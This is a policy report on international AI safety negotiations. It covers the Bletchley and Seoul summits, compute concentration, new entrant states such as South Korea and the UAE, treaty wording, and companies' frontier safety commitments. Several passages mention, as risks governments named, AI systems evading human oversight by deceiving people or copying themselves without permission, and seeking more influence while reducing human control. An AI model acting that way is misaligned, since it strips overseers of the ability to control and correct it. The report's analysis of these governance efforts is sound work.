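# International negotiation on AI safety commitments and the role of new entrant states

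## How governments negotiate over AI, and which states count as new entrants

International negotiation on AI safety is governments' effort to agree on how to handle the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. It took its present form in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held a summit at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed, and Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. Governments also negotiate at the United Nations, in the Council of Europe (a human rights organization of 46 states, separate from the European Union), in coalitions of smaller countries, and in talks between the United States and China. Most of the texts they produce are voluntary. A small group of rich countries wrote the early texts, and since then states such as India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates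 have begun to host summits, draft texts and build their own models.

### Why governments negotiate at all

People anywhere can use a model released in one country, and a company that publishes a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) cannot recall them. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, warned in its *Preliminary Report* that advanced models may help novices commit fraud, attack computer systems or misuse biotechnology. It also found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. The panel judged that poorer countries are more exposed to misuse because they have less capacity to limit the damage, so even a state with no AI industry has a reason to join negotiations.

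Such a state has few other ways to influence development. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, by the panel's count, and they make the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. They also largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see only the results that the companies choose to share. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. A regulator in Nairobi or Oslo can ban a product at home, but that does little to prevent a cyberattack from abroad, and the regulator cannot order a laboratory in San Francisco to delay a release. The state can, however, seek commitments from the US government or from the laboratory itself.

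States also fear losing ground to rivals. Suppose two rival states can each either restrain their developers or race, and each ranks racing while the other restrains as 4 (best), both restraining as 3, both racing as 2, and restraining while the other races as 1 (worst). Racing yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival restrains, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise does not solve it, because each state can still gain by cheating after it signs. Verification (a means for others to check that a state is keeping its promise) can help, provided that a state caught cheating loses enough to make cheating unattractive.

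That ranking is an assumption, and a government could reasonably reject it. A government that expects uncontrolled AI to harm everyone, including the winner, will rank joint restraint first. It then has no wish to cheat and needs only some assurance that the other side ranks the outcomes the same way. This is probably the best argument for summit texts that do little except describe the risks, because governments may change their rankings if they come to share a view of the danger.

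Some governments come to AI negotiations for reasons other than safety. Organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This difference helps explain much of the disagreement over summit agendas.

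### Where the computing power and the models are

Officials most often quote figures that put the United States at 75% of the world's AI computing power, China at 15% and everyone else at 10%. The UN panel uses these figures for the 500 largest known clusters of AI chips in 2025. They come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which is based on a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, gives the same American and Chinese shares for May 2025.

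These figures are less reliable than their frequent repetition suggests. Epoch AI estimates that its dataset, which it has since retired, covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, though it considers the distribution broadly representative. The shares are also dated, because they describe the stock of chips in May 2025, which was much smaller than it is now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

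More recent data on who owns computing power show a similar pattern. Epoch AI calculated that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The difference between location and ownership matters to any country that hosts an American company's data centre and counts it as national capacity.

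The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The UN panel lists steps in the supply chain where one company holds at least 80% of the world market: the Dutch firm ASML in the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan's TSMC in leading-edge production, and the American firm Nvidia in chip design. China has been trying to build its own supply, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

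The usual measure for models is a list of "notable" ones that Epoch AI's staff select by hand for advances in the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, uses that list to credit the United States with 59 notable models in 2025 and China with 35. The UN panel adds 13 for the rest of the world. An earlier edition of the chapter, based on a February 2026 snapshot, credited the United States with 50, China with 30, South Korea with five, and Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong with one each. The totals evidently depend on the date of the count, but the United States ranks first and China second in both editions. A model with authors in two countries counts for both.

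The three highest-scoring models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in September 2026 were GPT-6 Astra (166), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and GPT-5.6 Sol (162), all from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. China trails by less than its share of computing power would suggest. Stanford HAI (2026) estimated that Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese model by 2.7% in March 2026.

### Traditional leaders, new entrants and middle powers

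The term "traditional leaders" covers the United States and China, which lead development, together with the governments of the G7 (the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom) and the European Union, which wrote the first international texts. Many of the governments that wrote these texts have relatively little computing power for AI. Germany, Japan and France, for example, used to lead in high-performance computing, but Epoch AI now considers their role in AI clusters marginal.

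A new entrant state is one outside the original group of negotiating states that has since become an AI developer, a summit host or a drafter of texts. A middle power is any state other than the United States and China that can affect outcomes, usually in a coalition. South Korea is both. Canada and Japan are middle powers but not new entrants, because they belonged to the original group.

The criteria for membership determine which states have a say. Before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed that a core group run the summits' work on advanced AI. The suggested criteria included national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over companies that build state-of-the-art systems, concentration of expert talent, and regulation in force or in preparation. They yielded 16 potential members, including India, Singapore, South Korea and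 the United Arab Emirates, but not Norway or any state in Africa or Latin America. Norway nevertheless joined Finland in September 2026 in a call for control of frontier AI, so a country can be a new entrant as a drafter while failing a test of technical weight.

The other main new entrants each have at least one developer worth knowing by name.

- **United Arab Emirates.** G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute publishes the Falcon models. The country is also working with the United States on a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity for AI data centres, as The National (2026) reported. For scale, Stanford HAI puts the capacity of all the world's AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts.
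- **South Korea.** LG AI Research, maker of the EXAONE models, released four notable models in 2025 by Stanford HAI's count, as many as China's DeepSeek. South Korea also leads the world in AI patents per head.
- **India.** In 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national large language model.
- **Singapore.** The public programme AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Singapore and Switzerland have the most AI researchers and developers per head.

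Neither India nor the United Arab Emirates appears in Stanford's country chart of notable models for 2025, although the chart covers only selected places. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes almost all leading general-purpose models to American and Chinese companies. It also warns that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI but lose practical control over its standards and safeguards. Several new entrants rely on them in this way, and buying more foreign chips would not obviously change that.

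### How a summit text is made

The AI summits developed without a charter, a permanent secretariat or membership rules, so the host government does most of the work and holds most of the power. The host picks the theme, and Velasco and colleagues observed that each summit's focus has largely followed the host's national priorities. The Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* describes a shift from frontier risks and safety research at the early meetings to the needs of Africa, Asia and Latin America in New Delhi. TIME judged that the Indian summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a venue for diplomacy.

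The host then draws up the guest list. The British government invited 27 states and the European Union to Bletchley Park, and a smaller group of leaders met on the second day and agreed an additional statement. The French government expected more than 90 countries in Paris. One invited delegation may only observe while another negotiates the text line by line. India, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates were all on the Bletchley list, but we cannot infer from the list alone how much they wrote.

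Next, the host's officials circulate a draft. Outsiders rarely see one, but *Leaked*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reproduced the Paris text as it stood on 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit opened. It began "Participants from XX countries", with the number still to be filled in, but it already included the priorities, the new initiatives and praise for earlier summits. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because every other government has to ask for changes and explain why it wants them.

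Governments negotiate summit texts through sherpas, the officials who prepare a summit on behalf of a head of state or government and bargain over the text before the leaders arrive. A sherpa can ask to delete a sentence, weaken a verb, or insert "voluntary" or "as appropriate", and can hint that the leader will not sign. The host's sherpa can warn that a public failure would be embarrassing. According to Velasco and colleagues, a prominent host gives negotiators visibility that they can use to extract commitments. The visibility also puts pressure on the host, because a president who has invited the world's press needs something to announce.

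Finally, leaders or ministers endorse the text. For a declaration, this usually means letting the host add the country's name to a published list, which doesn't have to happen during the summit. The European Union was still considering a draft a day after leaders met in New Delhi, according to MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026). At that point, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had more than 70 signatories and was delaying the text's release. "We are just trying to maximize the number," he said, in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Daily Sabah reported that the published list had 86 countries and two international organizations, while CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* gives a total of 91 countries and organizations.

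A host that wants 80 or 90 signatories has to drop whatever a few of them dislike, and the New Delhi text contained no concrete commitments. Most negotiations of this kind probably involve a trade-off between the number of signatories and the strength of the text. States can still refuse to sign, as the United States did with the Paris statement.

After a summit, nobody has the standing job of checking what the participating governments do, and the next host starts again with its own theme. To change this, Velasco and colleagues proposed that the core group choose hosts two years ahead, that three successive hosts share an agenda, and that a small staff stay on from one summit to the next. Hosts would lose some of the freedom that makes the role attractive to a head of government. Choosing hosts early has a counterpart in practice, since it was publicly known by February 2026 that the Emirates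 would host in 2028.

Companies and civil society groups attend these meetings, and a few executives now sit with heads of state. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states still have the deciding role in setting agendas, negotiating, and carrying out "soft law" (commitments without legal force). This seems right about who controls the texts, but the UN panel's findings on private firms show that states do not have the same control over the models.

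### The ladder of obligation

Summit texts, company promises and laws differ in whom they bind and in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Form | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair's summary | The host alone | Nobody | Nothing; other governments can disown it |
| Declaration | Governments, under the host's lead | Endorsing governments, politically only | Criticism and embarrassment |
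| Company commitment | Companies, often at a government's urging | The companies that make it, with no legal duty | Bad publicity and political pressure |
| Treaty | States | States that ratify it, once it is in force | Protest, any dispute procedure in the treaty, sometimes suspension by the other parties |
| Domestic law | A legislature | People and companies under its jurisdiction | Fines, orders, sometimes a ban |

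Declarations are weak because no court can hear a complaint when governments let one lapse. In Seoul, governments agreed to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, "with the ambition of" developing proposals before the Paris summit. Transformer pointed out that the leaked Paris draft did not mention thresholds.

Voluntary schemes can also be domestic. An American executive order of June 2026 sets up a framework for developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. Tanner and colleagues note that the order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, so a developer that does not take part breaks no law.

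Treaties take longer and reach less far than people tend to assume. A state's signature normally signals that it intends to join, and its duty begins after it ratifies the treaty, usually with its parliament's approval, and enough other states have ratified too. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules, then obliges each party to perform the treaty in good faith. This duty generally falls on the state, which typically has to pass or apply a domestic law to bind companies. The Council of Europe's AI convention works this way. States can also use an agreement to found an institution. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed.

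Domestic law has the heaviest penalties. Fines under the European Union's AI Act, which applies across its 27 member states, can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. But legislators can postpone laws they have passed, as the Union did in 2026 when it deferred the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

A commitment lower on the ladder may be more useful than one higher up. For example, a precise promise by a company that builds frontier models may change more than a vague treaty among states that have none. Lower commitments can also lead to higher ones. Velasco and colleagues credit the summit commitments with providing a basis for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

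Within any of these forms, much depends on the verb. Here are three invented clauses on the same subject.

> Participants note the value of testing frontier models before release and affirm that developers should carry out such tests.

> Participants commit to test frontier models before release and will share the results with one another by 1 June 2028.

> Each Party shall require developers in its territory to test frontier models before release and shall prohibit the release of any model that fails.

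In the opening clause, "note" records that a subject exists, and a government can note something it dislikes. "Affirm" goes a little further, expressing a shared belief about what developers ought to do, but it doesn't require any government to act. With "commit to", governments promise to do something themselves, and critics can check on the stated date whether they did it. That promise is still political, whereas "shall" in a treaty creates a legal duty, and here each state would have to change or apply its own law.

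Drafters usually keep "Parties" and "shall" for treaties and write "participants" and "will" when they want to avoid legal force. In the French government's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a draft for discussion, participants "commit to" a list of things that they "will" do. The leaked Paris draft uses weaker language. In it, governments "recognize" needs, "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there without renewing them. A treaty that uses "shall" can still require little. If each party "shall consider, as appropriate," the testing of frontier models, the obligation is legally binding, but a government could fulfill it by holding one meeting.

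## The Bletchley Park summit of November 2023

The British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the first day, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, the first joint statement by governments about the risks of frontier AI. On the second day, ten of those countries, the EU and a group of companies agreed to a separate statement on testing new models.

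### A narrow subject and a short guest list

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government told participants that the meeting would focus on the risks of misuse, such as using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions. Officials acknowledged that AI also brings misinformation, bias and mass automation, but left those problems to national governments and existing forums: the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process.

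This choice kept several divisive subjects off the agenda. British officials wrote about misuse by "non-state actors", and no government wants terrorists to get help with a biological weapon. Governments disagree much more about surveillance and military AI, which they use themselves. Discussing bias or copyright would also have led delegates to argue about their own laws and companies, whereas in 2023 hardly any country had laws on frontier models to defend.

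The organisers planned for about 100 participants because they thought a useful discussion had to be small. Two representatives of Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, began talks with governments and AI companies in early September. Black has also served as the UK's sherpa for the G7 and G20 (Ditchley Foundation, *Jonathan Black*). Clifford said that only companies building the most powerful models would attend, and he denied that the aim was to "pull up the drawbridge" (UKTN, 2023). The organisers were less strict in the end, and some 40 industry bodies came, including the trade association techUK. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 20 with headquarters in the United States.

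A short guest list also made the timetable feasible. British officials circulated a draft dated 16 October and wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, according to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023). Nine days is very little time for governments including those of the United States, China and India to agree on a text. The narrow subject and the small group probably both helped, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the text's lack of binding obligations.

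### The invitation to China

Foreign Secretary James Cleverly defended the invitation to China in September 2023. A series of security rows had strained relations with Beijing, including one over the arrest of a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act (LBC, *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, 2023). Liz Truss asked Sunak, her successor as prime minister, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to honour an agreement made at such a summit. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said that engagement made Britain look weak. But Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who favoured a tougher policy on China, broadly welcomed the invitation (Forrest and Devlin, *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*, 2023). He accepted that China might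 observe the others and then go its own way, but he did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started.

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) replied that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. His government then compromised by planning the first day for everyone and parts of the second for "like-minded" countries.

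It is somewhat unclear whether China took part in the second day. Britain did not list China among the participants, and the Chinese delegate, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, did not appear in the group photograph, but his ministry said afterwards that he had attended the ministerial meeting. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* adds that the ministry would not explain why China had stayed out of the agreement on testing.

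China endorsed the Declaration and, like every other country present, backed a scientific report on frontier AI, but it did not join the testing statement. By endorsing the Declaration, China still accepted on record, as did the United States, that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm. Sunak told reporters that events had refuted both those who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. He was right about the second group. Truss, however, had objected that China would not keep its word, and its endorsement could not show whether she was right, because the Declaration contains almost nothing that a government could break.

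### What governments agreed in the Declaration

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, has a wider scope than the summit's agenda. The governments first affirm that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible, and list the good it could do in health, education, food security and climate policy. They then discuss AI already in use in areas such as housing, employment and justice, where they say fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human rights need to be addressed and call all of these matters "critically important". But they only "welcome" other forums' efforts on these matters and promise none of their own.

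The Bletchley Declaration's next paragraph covers frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, along with some specialised systems that could cause similar harm. The governments attribute the danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted from it. They are especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that may amplify disinformation. They also admit that nobody fully understands these models' capabilities, which makes the risks hard to predict. In the best-known sentence, they warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

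The October draft was slightly more alarming than the final text. It linked catastrophic harm to the models' "most dangerous capabilities", which later became their "most significant capabilities". According to The National (2023), the draft also warned that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The final text has neither phrase. Evidently some government wanted a calmer description of loss of control, or British officials expected that one would, but the press reports do not name the government.

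Governments "resolve" to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. The qualifications in this part let countries with very different policies endorse the same text. The British government could point to the reference to a "pro-innovation" approach, its slogan at the time, and the European Union, then finishing an AI Act that sorts systems by risk, to the reference to classifying risks. The governments note twice that policies may depend on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so none had to change a law.

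The Bletchley Declaration's wording on companies is stronger, though still not strong. Governments affirm that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluations. They also "encourage" everyone involved to be open and answerable, in a "context-appropriate" way, about how they intend to track and reduce harmful capabilities, but don't require anyone to show those plans to a regulator. A developer could publish a short, vague plan and claim to have done what the governments asked.

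The Declaration closes with a programme of work in which governments will build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own risk-based policies, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. That meeting is the only promise with a date. The Declaration sets no capability threshold or minimum test, and gives no one the means to delay a release or check what governments do. It also does not address military AI, job losses or whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models.

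Delegates discussed stronger measures but left them for later summits, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Several participants suggested eventually putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Others raised the possibility of testing models early in training, and of presuming some models dangerous until their developers had proved them safe, with "gates" at certain capability thresholds. The summary does not name the countries or companies behind these proposals.

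An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called the Declaration a jumble of "commonplace platitudes" and pointed out that all 193 members of UNESCO had already adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Cuéllar (2023), whose organization, the Carnegie Endowment, attended the summit, instead saw "a major diplomatic breakthrough". The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, and the earlier text was about ethics in general, which weakens the comparison. At Bletchley, the two leading AI powers jointly acknowledged a specific danger from the most capable models, but the Lowy article is right that they agreed to do very little about it.

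### The second-day statement on safety testing

The governments behind the testing statement were the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) and three Asia-Pacific countries (Australia, Singapore and South Korea), together with the European Union. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list the other 18 countries that endorsed the Declaration, which include China, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Brazil.

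Until then, as Sunak had complained in his speech, only the organisations developing AI had been testing its safety. In the statement, governments recognise that they have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models before and after deployment. They plan to invest in public testing capacity, work towards shared standards, and pass results to other countries where a model will be deployed, if they can do so safely.

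Each government would oversee tests of the models developed within its borders. In practice, that gave most of the work to the United States. Governments elsewhere kept their existing powers to protect their citizens, but a country such as Kenya would depend on a foreign government's willingness to share its findings.

The host described the result in stronger terms than the text supports. Reuters reported that Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before their release, and the chair's summary refers to an agreement on "state-led testing". But in the statement itself, governments mostly "plan to" do things "depending on their circumstances", and no company promises to hold back a model that performs badly. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes both Bletchley texts as thin on detail.

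Britain took one concrete step at the time of the statement, launching its AI Safety Institute, a government body, to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The companies made more detailed promises at the next summit, in Seoul.

### Whether the other invited states affected the text

About half of the governments at Bletchley were not traditional leaders. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees (2023) included India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Rwanda. Chile endorsed the Declaration although it was not on the list, and New Zealand, which was listed, endorsed it only in October 2024.

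No public record credits any of these governments with a particular phrase. The most likely traces of their influence are the passages on bridging the digital divide, helping developing countries build AI capacity and meeting the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. The chair's summary also records a concern, attributed only to "participants", that developing countries may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects.

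China made similar points in public. According to Reuters, Wu told the summit that countries have equal rights to develop and use AI regardless of their size. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* adds that his delegation wanted developing countries to have more representation in AI governance. But the British hosts had their own reasons to include such language. One of their five objectives was to showcase AI "for good globally", and at the summit they announced an £80 million development programme for Africa with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners. Only a comparison with the full October draft could show whether the guests or the hosts introduced the development passages.

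The evidence that new entrants influenced the process is stronger. South Korea secured the next summit, and both it and Singapore joined the testing statement. Both countries had technical expertise and close ties to Washington, which may have mattered more than anything they said at Bletchley. The record clearly shows only that India, the United Arab Emirates and the African states were invited.

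### The International AI Safety Report

A week before the summit, Sunak proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The countries and organizations attending would nominate its members, and the panel would publish a report on the state of AI science. All the countries at Bletchley backed a version of this idea, which led to the "State of the Science" report, now called the International AI Safety Report.

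The report's mandate was to assess the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, so that governments could argue about policy from the same evidence. The British science ministry commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the writing group. Academics write the report with advice from an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each participating government names a representative. Sunak had originally proposed that governments nominate the panel that produced the report.

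Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a stake in the conclusions but also lets a reluctant state weaken a sentence. Bengio's writers do not need that approval, which makes their report more independent, but governments can dismiss its findings more easily because they never agreed to them. The advisory panel still gives a country without a frontier laboratory an easy way to put one of its own experts in contact with the people who assess the evidence.

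The International AI Safety Report appeared in an interim version in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Bengio again chaired the second edition, which is the current one. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and its advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report covers what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how developers and governments can manage those risks. It leaves the choice of policies to governments. The United Nations' scientific panel is a separate body.

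### Present harms and absent countries

Critics complained before the summit that a focus on the frontier let companies avoid responsibility for products already on sale. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had called "frontier model" an "undefinable moving-target term" that excludes existing models from regulation. He was responding to an industry definition that covered only models *exceeding* the capabilities of the best existing ones. The British definition also included models that *match* them, which partly answers his objection. But a model can still drop out of the definition when rivals overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

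The organisers replied that they did not mean to minimise other harms and that existing forums could address them better. They also held or supported 24 events outside the summit. Participants raised deepfakes, discrimination, fraud and job losses, according to the UK government's summary of its pre-summit engagement (2023). Critics were also on the guest list for Bletchley itself, including the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for their work on the present harms of AI. According to the chair's summary, participants agreed that work on frontier risks does not rule out work on existing ones.

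This is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, but it works better for countries that can raise their concerns elsewhere. A British or German official concerned about biased hiring software could pursue the matter at the OECD, the Council of Europe or the G7, but no African state belonged to any of the three. The British government designed the outside events mainly to hear domestic views, so they did not fill that gap.

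The charge that the summit ignored most of the world is partly true. The Declaration's endorsers included China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, but only 28 of the UN's 193 members endorsed it. Even if the European Union spoke for its other 21 member states, 144 countries had no part in the text.

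## The Seoul summit of May 2024 and the companies' safety commitments

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second AI summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. Governments agreed two texts, and 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a document stating the level of risk it would refuse to accept, and to hold back any model whose risk it could not keep below that level. The number of signatories later rose to 20, and 12 of them had published their documents by December 2025.

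### What South Korea gained as co-host

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired a leaders' video meeting on the first day. Their technology ministers, Lee Jong-ho and Michelle Donelan, chaired a ministers' session the next day. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the leaders discussed innovation and inclusivity as well as the commitments made at Bletchley, where safety had been almost the whole agenda.

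The leaders confirmed the wider scope in the Seoul Declaration, calling safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". The ministers' statement, published with it in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Under innovation, ministers undertook to make AI resources easier for start-ups and universities to get, and said they intended to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. Under inclusivity, they committed to promoting AI education and recognised a need for joint research and training with developing countries.

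This agenda suited South Korea, which makes chips and models and wants to sell both. Ministers encouraged the use of "low-power AI chips". South Korea, as a chip exporter, had good reason to want that phrase included, though the public record does not show which delegation proposed it. Two South Korean companies signed the commitments alongside Google and OpenAI. South Korea was the first host from outside the G7, and it helped run the process within months of attending as a guest.

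South Korea's gains were limited. Britain co-chaired both sessions and first published the texts on its own website. Because the leaders met by video, Yoon also missed the publicity of receiving them in person. Safety remained the most concrete part of the summit, since the ministers' only new piece of work with a target date concerned dangerous capabilities. South Korea's more lasting contribution was probably a precedent that let later hosts who cared more about growth or development add their own priorities and still claim to continue what Bletchley had started.

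### The two government texts and China's absence

| Text | Date | Who agreed to it | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, with an annexed Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | Three shared goals; cooperation between government AI safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Ministers of 27 countries and a representative of the EU | Descriptions of severe risks; a plan to propose thresholds |
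| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Safety frameworks, thresholds, and a promise to hold back models that are too dangerous |

The leaders of the G7, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration. The same governments had backed the Bletchley testing statement. The declaration is general, and in it the leaders only "note" the companies' commitments, which two of their governments had just helped to obtain.

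India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia joined only the ministers' statement, which was the more specific text even though more countries agreed to it. Ministers recognised that a frontier model could pose a severe risk if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

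That passage is blunter than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, whose negotiators had dropped similar warnings from the draft. Six months later, ministers from 27 countries agreed to name "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a danger. China's absence may not explain the change, because China may not have been the government that wanted softer wording at Bletchley. The scientific debate had also advanced, and an interim version of the International AI Safety Report had just appeared.

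China took part in the summit but endorsed neither government text, for reasons that are unclear. The only Chinese name on any of the Seoul texts was therefore that of a company, Zhipu. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's briefing, notes China's absence from the ministers' statement. Brazil, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, is missing from that statement too.

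The ministers also accepted a role for governments in managing the risks of frontier models within their own jurisdictions and in promoting outside evaluations of them. They planned to work with companies and academics on thresholds for severe risk, which the leaked Paris draft later left out. Without those thresholds, outsiders had no public standard for judging the ones the companies set themselves.

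### What the companies promised

Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their models before release. Weeks before the Seoul summit, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a late April 2024 Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Britain and South Korea, the summit's hosts, probably could not have obtained more than a voluntary text. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) points out that Britain lacks both the United States' direct influence over the AI industry and the European Union's ability to shape markets. South Korea had even less influence over American laboratories.

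The companies' text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four set out the central procedure. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

1. **Assess the risk.** The company examines a frontier model before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It considers what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work.
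2. **Set thresholds.** The company states the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless it took adequate precautions. It explains how it chose that point, gives examples, and monitors how close its models are.
3. **State the mitigations.** The company describes how it will keep risk below the threshold, for instance by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting unreleased weights from theft.
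4. **Act when a model reaches a threshold.** The company continues only if it judges that the risk left after mitigation would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

In the other four paragraphs, companies commit to keep improving these methods, to assign staff and responsibilities, to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, and to explain how outsiders are involved. They may keep information from the public if it would increase risk or disclose commercial secrets, but should still share more detail with "trusted actors" such as their home governments.

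*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the procedure to the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in September 2023. Anthropic developed that policy with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. In such policies, companies promise that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards will be in place. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached one of the policy's capability thresholds. Before releasing the model, it therefore strengthened the security of the model's weights and made the model harder to trick into giving dangerous help. Reaching a threshold usually leads to more safeguards, and the promise to hold a model back applies only if those safeguards are not good enough.

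How much the commitments restrict a company therefore depends on the threshold, which the company sets itself. The company also runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Home governments may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate", but they have no veto. A company that set a very high threshold could keep every commitment without ever having to delay a release.

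The signatories also state that their approaches "may evolve", provided that they explain the changes in public. Some flexibility is necessary because tests go out of date within months. But the clause covers the approaches described in all eight paragraphs, which on a literal reading include the promise to hold models back.

### Signatories from the new entrant states and China

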